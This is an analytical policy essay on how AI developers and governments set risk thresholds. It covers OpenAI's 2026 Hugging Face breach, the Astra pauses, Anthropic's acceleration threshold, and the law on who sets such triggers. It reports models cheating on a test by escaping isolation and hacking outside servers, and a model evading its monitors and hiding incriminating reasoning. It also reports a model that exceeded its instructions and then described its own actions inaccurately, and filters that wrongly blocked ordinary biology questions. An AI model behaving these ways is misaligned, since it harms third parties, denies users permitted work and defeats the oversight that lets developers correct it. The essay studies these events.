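Developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a bypass was. After the ban, Anthropic published a draft of a four-criteria scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

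| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools or models can do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or attack it works for | A single flaw | Many different targets and techniques |
| Ease of use in an attack | How little effort it takes to turn the bypass into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
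| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a confidential report | The technique is already public |

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the bypass is at level 0. Otherwise, assessors can raise the level above the total, for example if the problem has no quick fix, but they cannot lower it. This rule allows some false alarms in order to avoid misses.

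A scale like this can help match the response to the danger. The next table applies the S/H rule to two responses, assuming that each prevents all the harm. The figures are illustrative. A level 4 bypass would do harm of 1,000, and each lower level would do a fifth as much as the one above. A narrow fix would cause a loss of 1, and withdrawing the model would cause a loss of 100.

| Level | Harm (H) | Chance of harm that justifies a narrow fix | Chance of harm that justifies withdrawal |
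|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12.5% | never |
| 2 | 40 | 2.5% | never |
| 3 | 200 | 0.5% | 50% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

If Anthropic's tests were right, the June bypass would be at or near level 0, and neither response would be worthwhile. Officials who disagreed would have to name a capability that the bypass unlocked and other models lacked. On 18 June, Representative Sam Liccardo and three other members of Congress asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether the worrying capability was unique to one model, and whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard.

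The draft has two weaknesses. Anthropic would often be grading bypasses of its own models, so it has a reason to find that they add little. Matching responses to danger also requires a commitment at every severity level, but Anthropic has so far promised a specific response only for the most severe class, for which it would begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

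Measuring capability gain against existing tools can also understate danger. Anthropic illustrates the method with Log4Shell, a software flaw made public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find it then would have scored high if no other tool could, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it. That makes sense for a flaw that defenders know about. But if several companies' models become better at attacking at the same time, each company can cite the others' models to give its own bypasses a low score, even while the total danger rises. OpenAI's clause on marginal risk has the same problem.

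### GPT-5.6's staggered release

The government's next intervention came before the models were released. On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, a family of three models led by Sol. It had planned to release them to everyone that day, but the government asked it to start with a small group. About 20 companies got access, all with government approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). CAISI then tested the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The public got access on 9 July, 13 days after the announcement.

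OpenAI's own threshold did not require this delay. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found possible starting points for an attack but did not produce a working one, so OpenAI judged it to be below the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model to only Trump-approved customers*, also report that OpenAI planned two more weeks of human testing before the general launch, using some of the delay to look for weaknesses.

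A staggered release does less harm than a recall. No one had built work around GPT-5.6, and 20 companies could use it during the tests. Under the S/H rule, officials could therefore justify the staggered release with weaker evidence of danger than they needed to withdraw Fable 5. But the public does not know what evidence officials had or what the tests found, so it cannot tell whether the alarm was false. The delay also gave the approved companies a head start over their competitors. OpenAI said this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them.

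### Licensing in practice

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports both the news that the administration had given GPT-5.6 a "green light" and a White House official's reply that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. Trump's executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary testing, also disclaims any licensing requirement.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. He says no single step created it, but after the government forced Anthropic's models off the market, every other developer knew what could follow if it refused a request. In October, Conner added in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing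 System* (2026), published by the legal site Lawfare, that the administration had still not released its testing framework, and that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether developers could also share those models with foreign governments.

Kessler's testimony in July supports Conner's argument. Kessler said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models if they stay outside the executive order's voluntary process. The critics come from different political camps. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the Biden administration, called it "almost vibes-based", PYMNTS reports.

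Developers have less certainty in one respect than they would under an ordinary licence. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about Fable 5's release and that officials had not objected. When the officials changed their minds three days later, Anthropic had no formal licence to rely on.

The legal authority for the controls may not survive a legal challenge. Export control experts told Reuters that the rules do not cover remote access, which is how people use these models. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the June letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

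Secret criteria can also cause both false alarms and missed dangers. A developer that does not know what will trigger a recall may hold back a harmless model. A company that finds a bypass may hesitate to report it after seeing Amazon's report end in a shutdown, which makes it more likely that a dangerous bypass will go unfixed.

Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily. He wants Congress to grant that power explicitly, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Under such a law, the government could still have suspended Fable 5 on 12 June, but it would have had to disclose its action and defend it in court if Anthropic sued.

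## OpenAI in 2026: the Hugging Face breach and the Astra pause

The US government withdrew Claude Fable 5 over a bypass that nobody has publicly shown to have caused harm. A month later, in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing did cause harm when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In August, OpenAI slowed work on a new model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the most dangerous level in its safety framework. The breach and the slowdown happened at the same company within a month, so they allow some comparison between the effects of a failure and those of an alarm.

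### The breach

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI explains that it ran these tests without all the safeguards used in its public products and relied on isolating the models from the internet. The isolation failed, and from 11 July the models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) reports that the models hacked four other services, which OpenAI had not named.

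Nobody had told the models to attack these companies. They were mostly trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers elsewhere. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and most of the activity came from agents stuck on those 198.

An internal research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible for the break-in. OpenAI never intended to release that model. Copies of Sol also took part, reproducing one of the attacks and putting some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI had released Sol to the public on 9 July, two days before the break-in.

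Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model powered them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's security alert came three days later, eight days after the break-in began. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", though the harm was far below the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's framework.

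### What "High" and "Critical" mean

OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds for cybersecurity.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Put security controls in place, and have adequate safeguards before release |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Halt further development until safeguards and controls meet a stricter standard |

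Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach a High rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026, and it rated Sol as High too.

### A weak response to a known danger

Sol was already above the threshold, so its danger had not been missed, and a lower threshold would have changed nothing. OpenAI's response failed because the company had put its strongest safeguards on the product that customers used but left them off some of its internal tests.

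Those safeguards seem to have worked where OpenAI applied them. In tests after the incident, running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce its tendency to attack surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. OpenAI could not have used every safeguard in the earlier tests, because it can't measure how well a model attacks if the model refuses to attack. But monitoring would not have interfered with the measurement, and OpenAI's monitors did not cover those tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is probably optimistic, because the company had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

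The internal model is more likely to have been a miss. It found and exploited several previously unknown flaws without human direction, which resembles the first half of the Critical definition, though the systems it attacked may not count as hardened or critical. OpenAI later described Astra as the first model it had designated Critical, so the internal model had not received that designation. If it should have, the framework would have required much stronger protection during development.

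OpenAI had also received warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission. In early July, unauthorised activity by agents caused an outage, after which OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing. The people who handled the outage did not know how significant the agents' activity was. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticises the company for patching the immediate flaws without dealing with the behaviour behind them. The evidence existed but did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests, so a better capability threshold would not have fixed the problem.

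CSIS also points out that a model can be capable of harm without being misaligned (behaving in ways its developers did not intend), and vice versa. OpenAI's thresholds measured capability, but the breach happened because capable models also ignored limits. A capability score gives little information about whether a model will do that.

OpenAI's fixes are consistent with this reading. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for every model at Sol's level or above. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, with rewards for success. OpenAI did not change the High threshold but added precautions for models that had crossed it.

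### The August alarm

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. Astra was not involved in the breach.

OpenAI acted as a precaution, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, but its measures disrupted much more than a narrow filter would. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring Astra wherever it worked as an agent, including in training. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

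Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and product work continued. OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development for safety reasons, according to Forlini.

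In the new monitoring system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If the system finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. Pausing when in doubt should reduce misses, but each false alarm that takes longer than half an hour to resolve will interrupt research, and OpenAI has not said how often that happens.

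### What the precautions cost

OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The company said it would not charge customers for the monitoring, but it did not disclose how much of its computing it now monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The overhead would equal 2% of OpenAI's computing if a tenth of that computing were monitored, and 10% if half were.

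OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no figure. The only outside estimates are for the investigation of the breach. Forlini reports that experts told Fortune the computing for that investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That range excludes staff, outside advisers and whatever Hugging Face spent.

At a 20% overhead, monitoring $20 million worth of computing costs $4 million, and monitoring $75 million worth costs $15 million. Monitoring therefore roughly pays for itself in saved investigation costs alone if it prevents one such breach for every $20 million to $75 million of computing it covers. OpenAI may do far more monitored work than that between breaches. If so, the case for monitoring depends on the other harm a breach does, including the small chance of a much worse one.

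The slowdown is harder to attribute to one event. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the two-week pause to the aftermath of the breach, while the August announcement cited both the breach and Astra. Company representatives told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face breach. Some of the slowdown would therefore have happened even if Astra had turned out to be harmless, so not all of it should count as S for the Astra alarm.

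### Anthropic's position

On 14 August Anthropic took a different position, arguing that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public.

The contrast between the two companies was smaller than it looked. Anthropic disclosed at the start of September that it had paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The pause followed two incidents in which its models misbehaved, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a UK government test. Anthropic could pause some training and still consistently believe that its safety case did not require it. But for part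 of August, outsiders were comparing the two companies without knowing about the pause.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's pause and argued that a developer should take as long as it needs to meet a reasonable safety standard, with no delay fixed in advance. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". He added that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. The two views are compatible if a developer publishes its safety standard before it pauses. In August OpenAI was still working out its standard.

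### How OpenAI released a "Critical" model

OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical. In tests led by experts, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said Astra's safeguards were already good enough for release. OpenAI therefore never declared a model Critical while admitting that its safeguards were inadequate, which is when the framework's halt would apply most clearly. The partial pause in August served part of the halt's purpose. Still, a company that declares a model Critical only once its safeguards are ready can avoid the strictest consequence of its own threshold. OpenAI may also simply have needed three weeks to finish both the tests and the safeguards.

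OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the plan on 18 August, and OpenAI said the revision would combine safeguards for training and for release. That would address the gap the breach exposed. But OpenAI released Astra under the existing framework and judged for itself whether the safeguards met the framework's requirements. It did not cite the framework's clause on competitors as a reason for the release.

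Astra became public as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, with these protections:

- Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first, with approved defenders to follow.
- OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. It refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol.
- Accounts that OpenAI considered higher-risk met stricter refusals.
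- A monitor read the model's reasoning and actions and stopped work that appeared unauthorised.

OpenAI needed several layers of safeguards because the model's refusals don't stop every attempt. If 8.5% of attempts get past the model and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker can learn from failures, which makes persistence more useful, so account monitoring and separate classifiers have to catch repeated attempts. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would also interrupt legitimate work, some of it unrelated to security, so Astra's users had to expect wrongly blocked requests like those on Claude Fable 5.

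The evidence about Astra's behaviour was mixed. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems. Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But on 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks tamper with software that others rely on.

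Both results can be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. OpenAI had designed its test around a failure it already knew about and was training its models to avoid. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford pointed out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem does not necessarily remove the cause. The institute's result is a better guide to how Astra behaves in situations OpenAI did not anticipate.

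OpenAI also acknowledged that its monitoring might work less well on Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could control its written reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers instructed it to. If later models get better at this, the same monitoring will prevent less harm, so e, the share of harm that acting prevents, will fall.

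### The September halt

OpenAI stopped again within weeks, after disclosing cases in which AI agents went beyond their instructions, including by accessing government websites without permission. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that in the week of 21 September the company paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. On 28 September it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

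Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that in tests the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then describe inaccurately what it had done. Beaumont describes the release as delayed, while IANS says it was cancelled.

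OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved, not because it reached a capability threshold. OpenAI had already released one Critical model, so reaching that threshold again would not by itself have stopped the next release. The decision to withhold Astra was an improvement on July, when OpenAI continued testing despite evidence of unauthorised behaviour.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the GPT-6.1 Astra pause was a false alarm. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported the pause and compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he told the Science Media Centre that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Inaccurate reports from the model would be a good reason for caution even if it rarely exceeded its instructions, because users and monitors would find it harder to notice when it did.

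### The UK test in December

Better evidence about Astra itself arrived on 1 December. The UK government's AI Security Institute had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, its hardest so far. When the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview in April, it could say only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy's designers had planned for likely threats, put the design through a security review and left no deliberate way in, so a model had to find its own.

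GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of GPT-6 Astra, compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, and Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

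Luck is unlikely to explain success in all 11 runs. A model with a 75% chance of compromising the network on each run would have only about a 4% chance of succeeding in all 11.

But the test had important limits. The institute switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, so the results do not show what someone could do with the public versions. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. These conditions applied to every run, so repeating the runs does not correct for them. If Sol had the same head start, its failures suggest that the error alone did not make the network easy.

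Other testers found a large but less complete improvement. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking skills, compared Astra with Sol in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* on tasks that included finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular, real systems: easy | 14% | 63% |
| Irregular, real systems: medium | 15% | 30% |
| Irregular, real systems: hard | 17% | 39% |
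| Irregular, real systems: elite | 0% | 0% |
| Irregular, complete attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| AI Security Institute, Zero Energy | no successes | 11 of 11 completed runs |

A model is Critical if it meets either half of the definition. The first half requires success against many hardened, real-world systems. The difficulty labels are imperfect, since Sol did slightly better on hard tasks than on easy ones, but Astra's failure on every elite task still leaves some doubt about whether it meets this half. Zero Energy is more relevant to the second half, which concerns a complete attack on a hardened target from a general goal.

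The December result therefore supports the August alarm. OpenAI had suspected that Astra was a step beyond Sol, and an outside laboratory later found a task that separated the two completely. OpenAI had finished developing Astra by the time of that test, so the model may have been somewhat less capable on 7 August. This does not weaken the case for the alarm, which concerned a model OpenAI was about to train further and release.

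The test shows that the ability was real, so releasing Astra with weak safeguards would have been a miss. It also does not show that the pause prevented an attack. How much harm would have followed a release depends on who used the model and how well their targets defended themselves. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

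### What waiting did to OpenAI's position

The displacement argument predicts that a company that waits will lose ground to its rivals. OpenAI waited several times in ten weeks.

| What OpenAI held back | How long |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks after the breach |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold on 18 August, restarted on 28 August |
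| Public release of Astra | 27 days from the first warning |
| Training of its most advanced models | From the week of 21 September until OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Withheld on 28 September |

The length of the delay can't be determined from the 27 days, because OpenAI had not announced a release date for Astra before the warning and might have needed some of that time anyway.

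There is no sign that the August pause left OpenAI unable to compete. When it released Astra, it claimed the best results available in computer use, coding, science and professional work, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. Three months later it had a newer public model that compromised the institute's hardest network in every run. The institute compared only OpenAI's models, though, so its results don't show how the company ranks against its rivals. In September, Karpf judged that Anthropic was winning the AI race.

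The pauses may still have hurt OpenAI's business. The Next Web reports that Altman said the pause would affect later models, not those OpenAI was about to ship, so Astra's launch came too early to show the full effect. Without the pauses, OpenAI might have released a better model sooner or gained more customers. It has not published figures that would separate those losses from other changes in its business that autumn.

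The case is also a poor test of what happens to a company that slows down alone. Anthropic paused some training for several weeks after its July incidents, and by Astra's launch Anthropic and Google were also limiting access to their most capable cybersecurity models. OpenAI's experience is evidence that a leading developer can slow down for a few weeks and remain competitive when its main rival slows down too. A six-month pause, or one in which rivals overtook the company, could turn out very differently.

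## Who pays for each error when developers set the trigger

OpenAI itself decided that Astra had become Critical, and then that its safeguards were good enough for release. Anthropic makes the same kinds of decision about Claude. The S/H rule gives the right cut-off only if whoever applies it counts all the harm from both errors. A developer that delays a harmless model loses revenue and time immediately. If it releases a dangerous one, most of the harm falls on outsiders, perhaps years later, and people may never trace it to the model.

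With S = 1 and H = 1,000, the best cut-off for society is 0.1%. A developer that bears all of S but only a tenth of H compares a loss of 1 with an expected loss of 100p, so it acts only when p is above 1%, a cut-off ten times too high. If tests put the chance of danger at 0.5%, leaving the model unguarded saves 1 but does expected harm of 5. The developer's share of that harm is only 0.5, so even an honest developer gains by leaving the model unguarded.

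A tenth may be too high. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. FutureSearch's median forecast in June 2026 valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion. If a disaster on that scale wiped out the company, its shareholders' loss would equal about 7% of the disaster's cost.

### When users pay for the false alarm

Developers don't bear all of S either. Customers lose the use of a delayed model, and patients are worse off if a filter slows medical research. The developer's cut-off is therefore S/H multiplied by the developer's share of S and divided by its share of H.

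| Developer's share of S | Developer's share of H | Developer's cut-off | Compared with the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 0.1% | Correct |
| All | 10% | 1% | Ten times too high |
| 40% | 10% | 0.4% | Four times too high |
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% | Correct |
| 2% | 10% | 0.02% | Five times too low |

A developer can therefore be too cautious as well as too reckless, depending on the precaution. A long delay stops income from every customer, so the developer bears much of the loss. A filter on biology questions costs the developer very little, because it harms only a small group of users, most of whom keep their subscriptions. But if the model helped a terrorist, news reports would name the company. I expect the same company to delay too rarely and to block specialists too often. The launch of Claude Fable 5, with filters that blocked school biology questions, fits the prediction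 about excessive blocking.

Missing a dangerous model harms the developer too. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" after its models broke into Hugging Face, and a worse incident could drive away customers and bring regulation. Caution may even benefit a developer financially. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news that it would delay its next model. A single rise is weak evidence, since investors may have been reacting to something else in the announcement, but it counts against the idea that investors always punish a delay. The delay still used scarce resources. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and other projects.

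### Producer risk and consumer risk

In factory inspection, producer risk is the chance of rejecting a good batch, which costs the manufacturer, and consumer risk is the chance of accepting a bad one, which costs the buyer. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette applied the distinction to hazards such as nuclear power and toxic chemicals in *Risk and Rationality* (1991). She observed that scientists usually guard against announcing a danger that isn't there, which protects producers. She argued that when assessors can't keep both risks low, they should put the public first, because the public usually knows less about the hazard, gains less from it, has not agreed to bear it and struggles to get compensation.

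Those reasons apply well to a pandemic or an attack on a hospital's computers, whose victims may never have used the model, but less well to filters and delays, because consumers bear part of the "producer" risk. A cancer patient whose treatment arrives a year late has not agreed to the delay either. Shrader-Frechette's argument is a good reason to distrust a cut-off that a producer has chosen, but it does not settle how low the cut-off should be.

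### Deciding how much evidence is enough

Richard Rudner argued in a 1953 paper, *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner's example was that people should demand more confidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. By his argument, a developer's threshold decision can't be purely technical, though developers often describe it as a technical finding.

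Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists can report the probability of a hypothesis, rather than accept or reject it, and let others decide what to do. This is practical for AI, because testers could publish the probability that a model is dangerous and leave the cut-off to someone who answers to the public.

Heather Douglas showed in 2000 why it is hard to separate estimating a risk from choosing which error to favour. Her main case was a study of rats fed dioxin, in which different groups of pathologists looked at the same liver slides and disagreed about how many showed cancer. Someone who sorts every doubtful slide into "no tumour" has favoured missing tumours over raising false alarms before calculating any probability. AI evaluators make similar choices when they decide how long to search for an ability or how to count an ambiguous answer.

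### Who sets the trigger in law

California, New York and the EU now regulate the most advanced models, but all three leave the developer to write its own capability thresholds.

| Rule | Who sets the threshold | What the authorities can do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Seek fines of up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
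| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | Seek fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, with a required safety margin | Under the EU AI Act, fine a developer or restrict or recall its model | Published in July 2025; enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No public threshold | Test models that developers volunteer | In effect; testing framework unpublished as of October |

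SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note that the fines apply to violations of the developer's own framework, and that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that promises little therefore has little to violate. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

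The fines are small for companies of this size. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of 2026 was $3.9 billion. A $1 million fine equals a little over an hour of that cash flow.

New York's law is similar. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that the amended law requires developers to register, publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The public cannot obtain those reports under the state's records law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced on 17 November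 a dedicated unit to enforce the law.

Both states also set a trigger of their own, counting a model as "frontier" only if it was trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That threshold may already miss dangerous models. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A company with one model above the threshold must still publish a framework, but its models below the threshold can escape the duties that apply to each frontier model.

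The EU Code gives the most detailed guidance on how developers should judge risk. It is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories define tiers of risk, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and may go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable after adding a safety margin. The margin must allow for abilities that improve after testing, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and attackers who get round safeguards. In effect, developers must treat doubt as a reason to take precautions. But the Code doesn't specify how big the margin should be, and each developer makes the first judgment of whether its own is big enough. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the developer searches for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

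The US executive order is the least clear about the trigger. Testing under the order is voluntary, yet officials forced Fable 5 off the market ten days after the order was signed.

Amodei had defended starting with transparency laws like those in California and New York, arguing that they would give lawmakers evidence for stricter rules later and avoid prescriptive rules that turned into "safety theater". Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* replied that this was too slow given his own estimate that powerful AI was only one or two years away. By the end of November 2026, Amodei had backed a federal power to pause training.

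### Anthropic judges its own acceleration

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is an example of a developer judging for itself whether it has crossed a line when the answer is close. The company can cross this threshold by doubling its earlier rate of progress.

METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's evidence in this area in its May review of the company's February risk report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low but found that the report did not establish this. The report's argument relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". That was a small mistake, but it is the kind of choice Douglas had in mind, and it favoured the conclusion that the model was safe.

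The public version of Anthropic's August risk report acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but put the gain at less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was a speedup factor just below two. It thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR, which read both versions, calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

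METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. The August statement was therefore probably literally correct, but it left out how close the call had been, which readers needed to know to judge whether the company should already be acting.

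In 2025, Anthropic switched on safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out danger, but in August 2026 it did not treat a plausible crossing of the threshold as an actual one. With a margin like the EU Code's, an estimate of 1.97 against a threshold of 2 would have been easy to decide, because the measurement error was far larger than the gap. In METR's main analysis of progress up to October, Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

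From all its evidence, most of METR's team concluded that progress had roughly doubled by October and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) took this to mean that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She works at METR but did not work on the project and had not seen the redacted evidence.

In its securities filing of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it declared the threshold met. If the July models had met the threshold, the declaration came 118 days late, and at double speed those days would have brought as much progress as 236 days at the old rate.

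Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The declaration appeared in a document for investors, who can sue under US securities law if a prospectus misleads them. The public has no similar right over a risk report. Anthropic's disclosures became franker in the one document where a misleading statement could cost it a great deal of money. This may be a coincidence, because the company was preparing to sell shares that month and had to update the filing anyway.

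Investors also had reasons to welcome the news. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI speeds up its research. The company therefore has a commercial interest in reaching the threshold, but also an interest in avoiding whatever restrictions follow. So far those restrictions are mild. Zinner lists plans to record critical development work, search for security threats and test safeguards more rigorously, while stricter measures are still only recommendations.

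### Liability and insurance

Liability moves part of H from the victims to the developer. If courts made a developer pay for all the harm its models caused, it would bear all of H instead of a tenth, and its cut-off in the first example would fall from 1% to the correct 0.1%. This would not require the government to decide which models were dangerous.

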